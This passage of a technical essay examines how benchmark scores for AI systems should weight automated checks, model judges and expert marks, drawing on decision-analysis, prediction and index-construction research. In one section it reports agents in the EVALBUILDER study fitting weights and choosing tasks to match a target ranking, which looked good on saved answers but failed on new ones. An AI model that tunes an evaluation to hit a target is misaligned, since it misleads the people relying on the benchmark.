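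They also object that the earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups. A later experiment by Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that splitting a criterion can either raise or lower its weight. They suggest that people's numbers mainly reflect how they rank the criteria by importance, and only partly how much more one matters than another. So there is stronger evidence that splitting changes weights than that it always raises them.

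The choice of method matters even when the same person answers every question. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2001) ran an internet experiment in which 407 people, mostly students, evaluated three jobs or careers they had chosen themselves. Each person picked two to five criteria and weighted them with five methods in random order: direct points, a version of pairwise comparison, swing weighting, the trade-off method, and a method that starts by giving the least important criterion 10 points.

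All five methods put the same job first for 281 people (69%) and produced the same full ranking for 227 (56%). Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency, which would also appear if people answered the same questions twice. The researchers attribute the differences in weights mainly to the numbers people choose. In pairwise comparison, people pick whole numbers from 1 to 9, and when the least important criterion is set at 10, they tend to pick multiples of 10.

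Participants' satisfaction ratings didn't identify a best method. They rated the results of direct points 2.43 and those of the trade-off method 2.76, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Asking experts whether the final scores look right is therefore unlikely to reveal which weights are best.

Nardo and colleagues show a similar effect on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. University enrolment got a weight of 0.18 when experts shared out points and 0.25 from pairwise comparison. Finland ranked first with both sets of weights, but South Korea rose from fourth with the first set to second with the other, and the Netherlands fell from eighth to eleventh.

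The trade-off method also has a bias. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weight three attributes of an apartment. The weights depended on whether every comparison involved the most important attribute or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the bias. The paper also reviews experiments on swing weighting in which people gave too much weight to minor attributes and too little to major ones.

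For a few components, swing weighting with clearly described end points still seems best, since experts judge the same quantity that the average uses. An evaluator could then check two or three of the resulting rates with trade-off questions. This would take too long for a rubric with dozens of criteria, and AI benchmarks mostly use simpler methods.

### How three benchmarks set their weights

For each task in Xpertbench, a language model drafts a rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then writes the final criteria, labels each one essential, important or optional, and gives it a weight from 1 to 10 based on professional judgment. A second expert reviews the rubric, including the weights, and can send it back. Senior experts also spot-check about 30% of the tasks. The score uses the weights but not the labels, so a label affects the score only if it influences the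 expert's choice of weight.

This review should catch a trivial criterion with a weight of 10. But it can't measure how far two experts' weights would differ, because the reviewer sees the first expert's number and may well accept an 8 where they would have chosen 5. The agreement figure that *Xpertbench* reports compares the model judge's preferences between responses with the experts' preferences, not one expert's weights with another's. The rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement was 52.0%. If there were no ties, the judge and the experts agreed 76% of the time.

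In Wang and colleagues' *LifeSearch* benchmark, annotators weight each criterion from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, according to how much it matters for the user's request. They also label each criterion "must have" or "nice to have", but that label goes only to the model judge and isn't used in the formula. The steps are coarse at the bottom of the scale, where raising a weight from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 11%.

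Wang and colleagues measured how well experts agree on whether a report meets a criterion. Two or three experts independently graded each of 20 reports, on 402 criteria in total. Their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.715, and they settled 65 disagreements by discussion. These figures show that experts can usually agree on whether a criterion is met, but they don't measure what weight, such as 0.3 or 0.9, the experts would give it.

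Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of seven systems with a human ranking of complete reports, and found a rank correlation of 0.89. This is weak evidence for these particular weights, because they are only one part of what the comparison tests, and quite different weights might have produced an equally high correlation.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ICBCBench*, use a panel. Their benchmark tests financial research, and each report-writing task has a rubric of 100 points, usually spread over 12 to 16 items in four to six groups. Financial experts draft the rubric, a language model refines it, at least three more experts review it, and the organisers settle the final version. A report's total score is then

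S = 0.8 × rubric score + 0.1 × citation score + 0.1 × source score.

The citation score is the percentage of cited claims that their sources support, and the source score measures how authoritative and recent the sources are. The paper explains the 80/10/10 split in one sentence, saying that it prioritizes analytical quality while still taking account of citations and sources.

These weights are harder to defend as trade-offs between the scores. A report with no supported citations loses only 10 points compared with one whose citations are all supported, and 12.5 extra points on the rubric make up for that. A bank might not accept that trade-off. An expert setting the weight of the source score would also need to know the score's realistic range. The score falls with a source's age, so a page from the most authoritative kind of source gets at most about 48 out of 100 once it is a year old.

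*ICBCBench* reports how closely experts agreed on scores. When experts marked the same reports, their rankings had a correlation of 0.638 and their marks differed by 15.36 points on average. A difference of that size in the rubric score changes the total by 12.3 points, more than the full range of the citation score. The true disagreement is probably larger, because the researchers left out cases in which the experts did not consistently agree. The remaining data came from 25 experts and 15 questions.

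All three benchmarks use a more careful method for setting weights than simply picking round numbers. However, they report agreement on verdicts, preferences or marks, which can be high even when experts disagree widely on weights. PaperBench doesn't report agreement on weights either. An evaluator could easily measure it by having a second expert weight a sample of rubrics without seeing the first expert's numbers, then comparing the weights and recalculating the totals. In their technology index, Nardo and colleagues publish the standard deviation across experts beside each average weight from pairwise comparison.

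### Pooling several experts

If several experts set weights independently, the evaluator has to combine them, most simply by averaging. If the experts instead compared components in pairs, the evaluator needs to take the geometric mean of their ratios, because an ordinary average can give contradictory results. For example, if one expert considers the checks four times as important as the human mark and another considers them a quarter as important, the ordinary average makes the checks 2.125 times as important as the mark and the mark 2.125 times as important as the checks. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

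Experts can also discuss their weights and settle on one set. Discussion helps when they disagree because one has misread a criterion or knows something the others don't. But a senior or confident expert may dominate the discussion, and the final weights won't show that this happened.

A Delphi process tries to limit that influence. The experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own over several rounds. Nardo and colleagues describe a similar option in which experts share out tokens repeatedly until their answers converge. Convergence may mean that the experts learned from one another's reasons, or only that they moved towards the middle. Publishing the first-round weights alongside the final ones would at least show how much the experts disagreed at the start.

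Pooling experts' weights can hide a disagreement that determines the ranking. Suppose the weights for A and B (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) are averages of two experts' weights.

| | Checks | Judge | Human mark | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Second expert | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.660 | 0.720 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.730 | 0.715 |

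The first expert's weights put A ahead by 0.090, and the second's put B ahead by 0.060. Because the total is a weighted sum, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the two experts' totals. A's lead of 0.015 under the averaged weights is therefore the midpoint between two opposite results, and it makes the systems look nearly equal although neither expert thinks they are.

The average can also go against the majority. If four experts on a panel of nine shared the first view and five the second, the average weights would still put A ahead by about 0.007, although the weights set by the majority favour B.

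Pooled weights also tend towards equality, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out in their notes on value trees. If each of three experts gives 0.8 to a different component and 0.1 to each of the other two, every component's average weight is one third. A reader would probably conclude that the panel considered the components equally important, although none of its members did. If the experts differ because they have different clients in mind, it is better to publish a separate total for each kind of client than to average the experts' weights.

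## Equal, fitted and model-generated weights

An evaluator can weight the three components equally, without consulting anyone, by averaging the sub-scores. This gives A 0.667 and B 0.717, so B leads by 0.050 instead of trailing by 0.015 as it does under the expert weights. Expert weights take time and money to obtain, and here they change the winner, so the evaluator should be able to say how they are better than equal weights.

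### The case for equal weights

The best-known argument for equal weights comes from research on prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brings together five studies in which people predicted an outcome from several measurements, such as a graduate student's grades from test scores and peer ratings. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome. "Inferred weights" best reproduce a person's own predictions. "Fitted weights" best predict the outcome in one set of cases, and the researchers then tested them on other cases.

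| Outcome | People's own predictions | Inferred weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | – |

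Equal weights beat the inferred weights in every study. Even random weights did about as well as the inferred ones on average, as long as each measurement counted in the right direction. This is only indirect evidence about the weights in a rubric, because nobody asked the participants to state weights or rates of exchange, and many of them were students.

Fitted weights beat equal ones only for the diagnoses, where the researchers had 861 patients and 11 test scores. For the grades, they had 90 students and 10 measurements. According to Dawes, equal weights usually predict new cases better when there are fewer than about 15 to 20 cases per measurement.

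Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why equal weights lose so little. Suppose the components are standardised and independent, and each ideal coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Replacing an ideal coefficient β with 0.5 loses (β − 0.5)² of the outcome's variance, or 1/48 on average. With three components, the expected loss is 3/48, or about 6% of the variance. (Wainer's printed figure is half that, apparently because of an averaging error.) Fitted weights can easily lose more than this on new cases, because they also fit the noise and odd cases in the original sample.

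The argument has conditions. Every component must point in the right direction and have a similar spread, so Dawes and Wainer standardise before adding. The components also shouldn't be negatively correlated. If X and Y are standardised and have a correlation of r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

The correlation between the two totals is 0.80 when r is 0, and 0.95 when r is 0.6, the average correlation between the five expert marks in the consulting benchmark. Changing the weights among those marks would therefore rarely change much. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.50 when r is −0.5, and to 0 when r is −0.8. An evaluator who scores both thoroughness and brevity, or both quality and cost, could well face negative values of r.

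The choice of weights also matters less when there are more components. Suppose every pair of components has a correlation of 0.2 and all components have the same spread. Totals with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then have a correlation of 0.96 with equally weighted totals. With 20 components and weights that vary by the same proportion, the correlation is 0.99. Even when the correlation over many systems is high, the weights can still change which of two close systems ranks higher if each leads on a different component, as A and B do.

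Equal weights also fail when one component is essential. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. An evaluator could fix this by giving correctness a larger weight or by making it a gate.

### Experts are better at choosing components than at combining them

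Dawes still sees a role for experts. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a fitted combination of the recorded features did predict survival. The doctors knew which features to look for but combined them poorly. If the same holds for consultants marking memos, their time is better spent choosing and marking criteria than weighting them.

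Dawes also describes a case with no outcome to predict. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city's policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight its stopping power against injury and danger to bystanders. The researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure people. The city adopted it.

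Equal weights contributed less to that success than they appear to. The new bullet beat the old one on both stopping power and harm, so any positive weights would have put it ahead. Only eight of the bullets were undominated, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both measures and better on one. The weights only determined which of those eight the city got. Equal weights were a compromise that every side could accept, but the research on prediction doesn't show that they are the right trade-off between an officer's safety and a bystander's.

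### Weights from a model's comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested whether a language model can supply better weights than equal ones. They used six benchmarks in which each example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decided whether each response met each criterion. Every weighting method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. A method got an example right when it gave the preferred response the higher total, and a tie earned half credit.

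To set the weights, GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the whole rubric, then judges which criterion in each pair is more important for that prompt. It compares each pair twice, in opposite orders, because the order can affect a model's answer. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number greater than 1. Otherwise the two count as equally important. Saaty's eigenvector method then converts these comparisons into weights. If the consistency ratio is too high, the model compares every pair again, given its earlier answers and reasons, and the new answers replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

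| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by GPT-4.1 | Lower weights for overlapping criteria | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
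| RewardBench 2, precise instructions (Precise-IF) | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

Pairwise comparison beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights at once, the gain over equal weights was less than a point on four benchmarks, and results were slightly worse on the other two. The benefit of pairwise comparison seems to come from asking for each comparison separately. When the model compared all the pairs in a single reply, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, which is lower than with equal weights.

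A method that gives less weight to overlapping criteria, but ignores how important each criterion is, came within 0.003 on two benchmarks. Equal weights therefore probably perform worse partly because they count the same quality several times.

Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which can overstate a method's accuracy if it is measured on the same examples. This is a minor worry for α, because accuracy barely changed once α was 2 or more. The gains also appeared with other models. Across five judges and six benchmarks, pairwise weights outperformed equal weights in 29 of 30 combinations and did slightly worse in the other.

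The choice of judge mattered much more than the weights. On JudgeBench, equal weights scored 0.589 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.802 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pairwise weights added 1.8 points for the weaker judge and 2.8 for the stronger. A team that has to choose between a better judge and better weights should get the better judge first.

These benchmarks only test which of two responses gets the higher total, so they provide little evidence about the rates of exchange behind it. Suppose a model ranks the checks above the judge's score, and the judge's score above the human mark. With α at 2, the weights are 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196, very close to the experts' weights, and A leads B by 0.728 to 0.716. With α at 5, the weights are 0.685, 0.234 and 0.080, and A leads by 0.798 to 0.712. The model's answers are the same in both cases, but if the client had set a pass mark of 0.75, A would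 fail with the first set of weights and pass with the second.

The study does not show whether the model's weights are as good as an expert's, because Yang and colleagues removed any weights that came with the rubrics and compared only automatic methods. They also warn that in specialised fields such as healthcare a model may lack the knowledge to judge which criteria matter, and suggest adding comparisons specified by experts. For example, a model with little knowledge of shipping contracts might give too little weight to the date of a fuel quote, even though that date can decide the recommendation.

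The number of model calls is another limit. A rubric with K criteria needs K(K − 1) calls, or 272 for the 17 criteria of a typical *Xpertbench* task, and the same number again if the answers need revision. But the weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so the evaluator computes them once per task, however many systems it tests.

Yang and colleagues also used the weighted scores as rewards to train three small models. Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with pairwise weights. Pairwise weights gave the best result on 14 of the 15 measures across the three models.

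### Weights fitted to verdicts on whole pieces of work

An evaluator can also work backwards. Experts grade whole memos, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce their grades. If yⱼ is the expert's overall grade for memo j and xᵢⱼ is its sub-score on component i, the usual method chooses the weights that minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ)².

People don't have to say how important each component is if the weights are inferred from their overall judgments, and the resulting weights are already rates of exchange between components. The inferred weights in Dawes's table were calculated this way, and in all five studies they predicted better than the people whose judgments they came from. A formula applies a person's priorities more consistently than the person does.

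Fitting weights requires a lot of graded work. By Dawes's rule, three components need about 45 to 60 graded memos, which is feasible. A rubric with 17 criteria needs about 255 to 340 graded responses to the same task, and the next task, which has a different rubric, needs a new set. Fitting is therefore more practical for the few weights shared across a benchmark than for the weights of individual criteria.

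In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of what happens with too few cases. They asked AI agents to build cheap benchmarks that rank models in the same order as an expensive one. One agent, running GLM-5.2, tried to reproduce the order of seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. The target was benchmark scores rather than human verdicts, but the statistical problem is the same. The agent wrote 50 tasks and graded the answers with programmed tests, a model judge and structural checks, which look for features of the code and explanation without running anything. It then tried seven sets of weights.

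| Tests | Judge | Structural checks | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 15 of 20 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15 of 20 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 12 of 20 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 14 of 20 |

The agent picked weights of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, which tied for the most correctly ordered pairs and had the higher correlation with the target scores. Zhu and colleagues report accuracies of 0.60 to 0.75, which look further apart than they are, since the winning mixture beat four of its rivals by a single pair. Before this round the agent's benchmark had ordered 13 pairs correctly, but the agent also repaired several cut-off answers in the same round, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new weights alone.

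The agent later averaged the scores of two judges and changed the weights to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, which kept 15 pairs in order. Zhu and colleagues then collected new answers from the same seven models and three others. The final benchmark ordered 11 of the original 20 pairs correctly and 24 of 42 pairs overall (57%), where guessing would get about half. The agent had changed other parts of the scoring by then, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the weights alone. But the good fit on seven models was poor evidence of how well the benchmark would order models on new answers.

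Another agent in the study, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fitted the choice of tasks instead of the mixture, which amounts to giving the rejected tasks a weight of zero. It searched a larger pool for nine tasks that reproduced the target order, then added 31 on which all seven models scored the same. The resulting benchmark ordered 90% of the pairs correctly on the saved answers. A 50-task version also reached 90% on the saved answers, but ordered only 55% of the pairs correctly on new answers from the same models.

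An evaluator who fits weights should therefore hold back some of the graded work and use it to compare the fitted weights with equal ones. If the fitted weights don't perform better on that work, equal weights are the safer choice.

More data removes the overfitting. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined ten model judges, each scoring one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They used 80% of their 2,000 answers for training. A plain average of the ten scores explained 49.8% of the variation in the target ratings. A small neural network explained 57.8%, and a simpler model that adds up a fitted curve for each judge explained 57.5%.

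In the model with fitted curves, the harmlessness judge contributed almost nothing. One likely reason is that few answers were harmful, so harmlessness seldom explained why one answer was rated higher than another. A component that hardly varies contributes little to a fitted model, even when a client would reject any answer that failed on it. Likewise, a regression on a hundred memos with no invented figures would show no effect of data integrity on the expert's grade.

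Fitted weights also depend on whose ratings they are fitted to. Sprejer and colleagues took their target ratings from a language model playing 14 characters, including a professor, a chief executive and a child. When they fitted each character separately, the share of variation explained ranged from 44% for the child to 69% for the student. When they distorted half the training ratings by squeezing them towards the middle of the scale, the share explained fell below 40%. Because no humans rated the answers, the experiment is evidence about the method, not about what people value.

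### Weights based on the judge's confidence

A rubric's criteria also differ in how reliably a judge can grade them. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Yang's, gives more weight to verdicts the judge seems sure of. The judge grades each criterion with six paraphrases of the same prompt. The majority decides the verdict, and the size of the majority indicates how stable it is.

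To turn this into a weight, Pan and colleagues use about 2,000 other judgments whose correct answers they know. For each, they calculate the distance between the share of "yes" votes and the correct answer, which is 1 or 0. The raw weight of a new verdict is then

(1 + number of known judgments at least as far from the correct answer) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of known judgments and the new verdict's distance assumes that the majority is right. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. If all six prompts agree, the distance is 0, every known judgment is at least that far away, and the raw weight is exactly 1. If the vote is 4 to 2, the distance is 1/3. Should 20% of the known judgments be that far off or further, the raw weight is about 0.20. Dividing the raw weights by their sum gives the final weights.

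The method improved on equal weights by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three judges and five preference benchmarks. Part of the gain comes from majority voting. With Qwen 3.8 Max as the judge on ResearchQA, equal weights and a single prompt gave an accuracy of 0.609. Voting raised it to 0.633, and the confidence weights then raised it to 0.692.

However, a judge can be more confident about a criterion that matters less. Pan and colleagues note that a judge can usually settle a question of format, while tone and quality of content are harder. Suppose a rubric for the shipping memo requires that it fit on two pages and that the recommendation follow from the figures. The judge votes 6 to 0 on the length and 4 to 2 on the reasoning, so the raw weights are 1 and 0.20. A short memo with bad reasoning then scores 1/1.2, or 0.83, and a long memo with good reasoning scores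 0.17. Equal weights would give both 0.50, and most clients would prefer the long memo with good reasoning.

The automated checks, the judge's criteria and the human mark measure different things. Weighting by precision alone is good statistics for several measurements of the same thing, but here it would give most of the weight to the automated checks, whether or not they tested anything the client cared about.

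Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Pan and colleagues prove that, if the known judgments are representative, the probability that a verdict is both correct and has a raw weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The proof doesn't limit how often wrong verdicts get high weights. If all six prompts lead the judge to the same mistake, that mistake gets a raw weight of 1. The weights also change from one response to the next, so the evaluator can't publish one fixed set of weights for experts or clients to check.

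The same experiments support Dawes's view that the choice of components matters most. With Qwen 3.8 Max and equal weights, accuracy on RubricBench was 0.791 with human-checked rubrics and 0.538 with model-written ones. Confidence weights raised accuracy with the model-written rubrics only to 0.551.

### What would make a set of weights correct

Expert weights are correct if the experts, or the clients they represent, would accept the trade-offs the weights imply. A benchmark of other people's preferences cannot prove these weights wrong, because a bank may reasonably care more about a wrong figure than the average reader does. Pairwise and fitted weights are judged by how well they match the labels or grades in a reference set, so they are only as relevant to a client as the people who supplied them. Confidence weights are meant to keep grading noise out of the total and do not reflect what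 the client needs. The argument for equal weights assumes that the total predicts some outcome and that small errors in the weights rarely affect the prediction.

None of these studies compares experts' stated rubric weights with equal weights on the same verdicts. An evaluator could run that test with little effort by asking clients to choose between pairs of finished memos, then counting how often each set of weights gives the chosen memo the higher score. Pairs like A and B would be the most useful, because the two sets of weights rank them in opposite orders.

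## Why a declared weight differs from a component's real influence

Wherever the weights come from, a component can affect the order of two systems only if they score differently on it. In a weighted average, A's lead over B is

S_A − S_B = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ_A − xᵢ_B),

so a component on which both score the same adds nothing. Suppose the consultants had given A, B and C 0.70 each. Under the experts' weights, A would lead B by 0.055, all of it from the checks and the judge. If the experts then raised the human mark's weight from 0.2 to 0.9 and kept the other two in the same ratio, A's lead would shrink to 0.007, but the order of all three systems would stay the same.

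Many benchmark items don't separate the models being tested. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models answered 143 of the questions correctly and all twelve failed 5, so 148 questions (36%) can't separate any two models. A question that k models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. One group of 134 questions, a third of the benchmark, provides 69% of the separations.

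### Spread and share of the variance

Most components do vary, but by different amounts. Suppose two components have a weight of 0.5 each, are uncorrelated, and have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20 across the systems. The variance of the total is

0.5² × 0.05² + 0.5² × 0.20² = 0.000625 + 0.010000 = 0.010625.

The narrow component accounts for 6% of the variance and the wide one for 94%. The wide component has four times the spread, and variance depends on the square of the spread, so it contributes sixteen times as much. For the two to contribute equally, the narrow component would need a weight of 0.8 and the wide one 0.2.

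The weights are squared too, so the shares would differ from the weights even if every component had the same spread. With uncorrelated components of equal spread, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. An evaluator who wanted shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would need weights of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

### Two measures of influence

Examination researchers have studied this problem for decades. Adams and Murphy (1982), in *The achieved weights of examination components*, use the term "achieved weight" for the degree to which a component contributes to the final results. One measure of it is the effective weight, which Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968:

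εᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, S) / var(S)

The numerator of a component's effective weight is the covariance between its weighted score and the total. This covariance is large when the component's scores vary a lot and systems that do well on it also have high totals. The effective weights of all components always add up to 1.

They can be negative, however. If A and B are the only systems, the effective weights are 6.67 for the checks, −3.00 for the judge and −2.67 for the human mark. The judge and the consultants both prefer B, while the total puts A ahead, so these two components pull against the final order. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that a negative number can't be a share of the variance. They propose the main effect, which the statistician Karl Pearson called the correlation ratio:

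ηᵢ² = var(E[S | xᵢ]) / var(S)

Here E[S | xᵢ] is the average total of systems with a given score on component i. The main effect is the fraction of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, among systems with the same score on that component. It is never negative, and it also works when the relationship between the component and the total is curved. When that relationship is a straight line, the main effect equals their squared correlation.

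With system C included, no effective weight is negative. The table uses the straight-line version of the main effect.

| | Declared weight | Effective weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Model judge | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Human expert | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

The human mark has a smaller declared weight than the judge but more influence, mainly because the human marks are twice as spread out. (Three systems are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a reliable estimate.)

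The main effects add up to more than 1 because each one also includes variation that its component shares with the others. Even a component with a declared weight of zero, and therefore an effective weight of zero, can have a large main effect if it is closely correlated with components that do count. The main effect therefore measures how well a component predicts the total, which is not quite the same as how much it contributes.

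### The dean's index

Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching, and office hours and administration. The dean wants all three to be equally important and so gives each a weight of one third.

In one version of the example, the three indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1. The main effect of publications is 7/9, or 0.778. The paper gives 0.016 for each of the others, but this appears to be a mistake, since its own formula gives 1/9, or 0.111, and the main effects of uncorrelated components must add up to 1. Publications therefore have seven times the influence of teaching, not the 49 times implied by the paper's figures.

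In the other version, the dean has standardised each indicator to a variance of 1, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7.

| | Declared weight | Main effect | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| Teaching | 0.333 | 0.657 | 0.386 |
| Office hours and administration | 0.333 | 0.657 | 0.386 |

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a researcher complaining that teaching counts about three times as much as publications in the index. The ratio of effective weights is only 1.7. The ratio of main effects is higher because the main effect of teaching includes its overlap with administration. By either measure, the complaint applies to the ranking of the whole faculty, but a professor still gains exactly as much from improving by one standard deviation in publications as in teaching.

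### University rankings and the Human Development Index

The same paper calculates main effects for six published indices. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, rescales these effects for two 2008 university rankings to add up to 100%. The table shows the results for the Times Higher Education Supplement's ranking of 400 universities, together with the 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), rescaled in the same way.

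| Index | Indicator | Declared weight | Rescaled main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher | Opinion of academics | 40% | 36% |
| Times Higher | Citations per faculty member | 20% | 17% |
| Times Higher | Staff-student ratio | 20% | 9% |
| Times Higher | Opinion of employers | 10% | 24% |
| Times Higher | International staff | 5% | 5% |
| Times Higher | International students | 5% | 7% |
| HDI | Life expectancy | 33% | 25% |
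| HDI | GDP per capita | 33% | 26% |
| HDI | Adult literacy | 22% | 24% |
| HDI | Enrolment in education | 11% | 25% |

Employer opinion has more than twice its declared share of influence, and the staff-student ratio, the ranking's main indicator of teaching, has less than half of its declared share. Part of the staff-student ratio's shortfall arises because the main effect, the measure of influence used here, squares the weights. Even if the indicators were uncorrelated and had equal spread, a declared weight of 20% in this ranking would give a main effect of about 16%.

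In the Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but the same influence. The four indicators have an average correlation of 0.74, so each ranks the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but the weights still matter to a government choosing between policies, because a given rise in the life expectancy score adds three times as much to the index as the same rise in the enrolment score.

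Negative correlations can push a component's influence even further from its declared weight. The Sustainable Society Index gives "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, 2/7 each, but the first had a main effect of about two thirds and the second had one below a tenth. This happened because countries that did well on some parts of the index tended to do badly on others.

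### When no weights give the intended influence

Developers could try to adjust the weights until each component has the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues show that, if the relationships are linear and weights may be negative, any given set of ratios between the main effects corresponds to exactly one set of weights that adds up to 1. If that set contains a negative weight, no set of non-negative weights can produce those ratios. They tried this on five indices that use weighted averages, and four needed negative weights. Only the Sustainable Society Index could be corrected with non-negative weights, by raising the weight of "sustainable world" to 0.41 and lowering that of "sustainable use of resources" to 0.16, among other changes.

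The reason is easiest to see with two standardised components whose correlation is r. The ratio of their correlations with the total is

(w₁ + r w₂) / (r w₁ + w₂).

If r is positive and the weights are non-negative, this ratio can't exceed 1/r, which it reaches when the second component has zero weight. The ratio of the main effects therefore can't exceed 1/r². If r is 0.8, that limit is about 1.56, so no non-negative weights can make one component twice as influential as the other by this measure.

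Effective weights don't have this limit. An evaluator can produce any set of positive effective weights by choosing suitable positive declared weights, unless one component is an exact combination of the others. In the same example, declared weights of 0.78 and 0.22 give effective weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The impossibility result is therefore a reason to choose the target measure of influence carefully, as well as a warning about weighted averages.

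### Overlapping criteria in a rubric

Rubrics often contain criteria that reward the same property. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a response beats a better one partly because overlapping criteria credit it repeatedly for one recommendation. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this repeated crediting to a doctor treating two blood markers of inflammation as independent evidence.

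Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and half of the systems meet each one. Three of the criteria always agree because they all depend on the live fuel price, and the other two are independent. Together, the three have a declared weight of 60% but account for 9/11, or 82%, of the variance in the total score. Each of the three has an effective weight of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for each independent criterion.

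Criteria can also fail together even when they measure different things. An agent that uses the $400 placeholder in the shipping memo gets the fuel cost wrong, which makes the spot-market total, the saving and the recommendation wrong too. The agent fails several checks, and the consultant will probably also lower the marks for data integrity and execution. In the consulting benchmark, a language model sorted the consultants' written reasons by type of fault and found cascading calculation errors in 96 of the 210 responses. The count is rough, because a simpler keyword classifier often assigned different tags.

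Asthana and colleagues report that, in their benchmark, the share of checks passed has a correlation of 0.80 with the average expert mark. Correlations between pairs of the five expert marks average 0.60 and range from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution). They think the five marks probably reflect two or three underlying qualities.

If the two layers have equal spread, their correlation of 0.80 gives each a main effect of 0.90 on the equally weighted total, so either one alone would predict most of the ranking. But if the five marks also have equal spread, their effective weights within the expert average all lie between 0.19 and 0.21, close to the declared 0.20, because each mark is about equally correlated with the rest.

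Uneven correlations are a bigger problem. *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026) describes a model judge that ranked summaries of computer code on five criteria. Accuracy, adequacy and two other criteria about content correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while conciseness correlated at 0.40. A reader would therefore learn much less about conciseness from the overall ranking.

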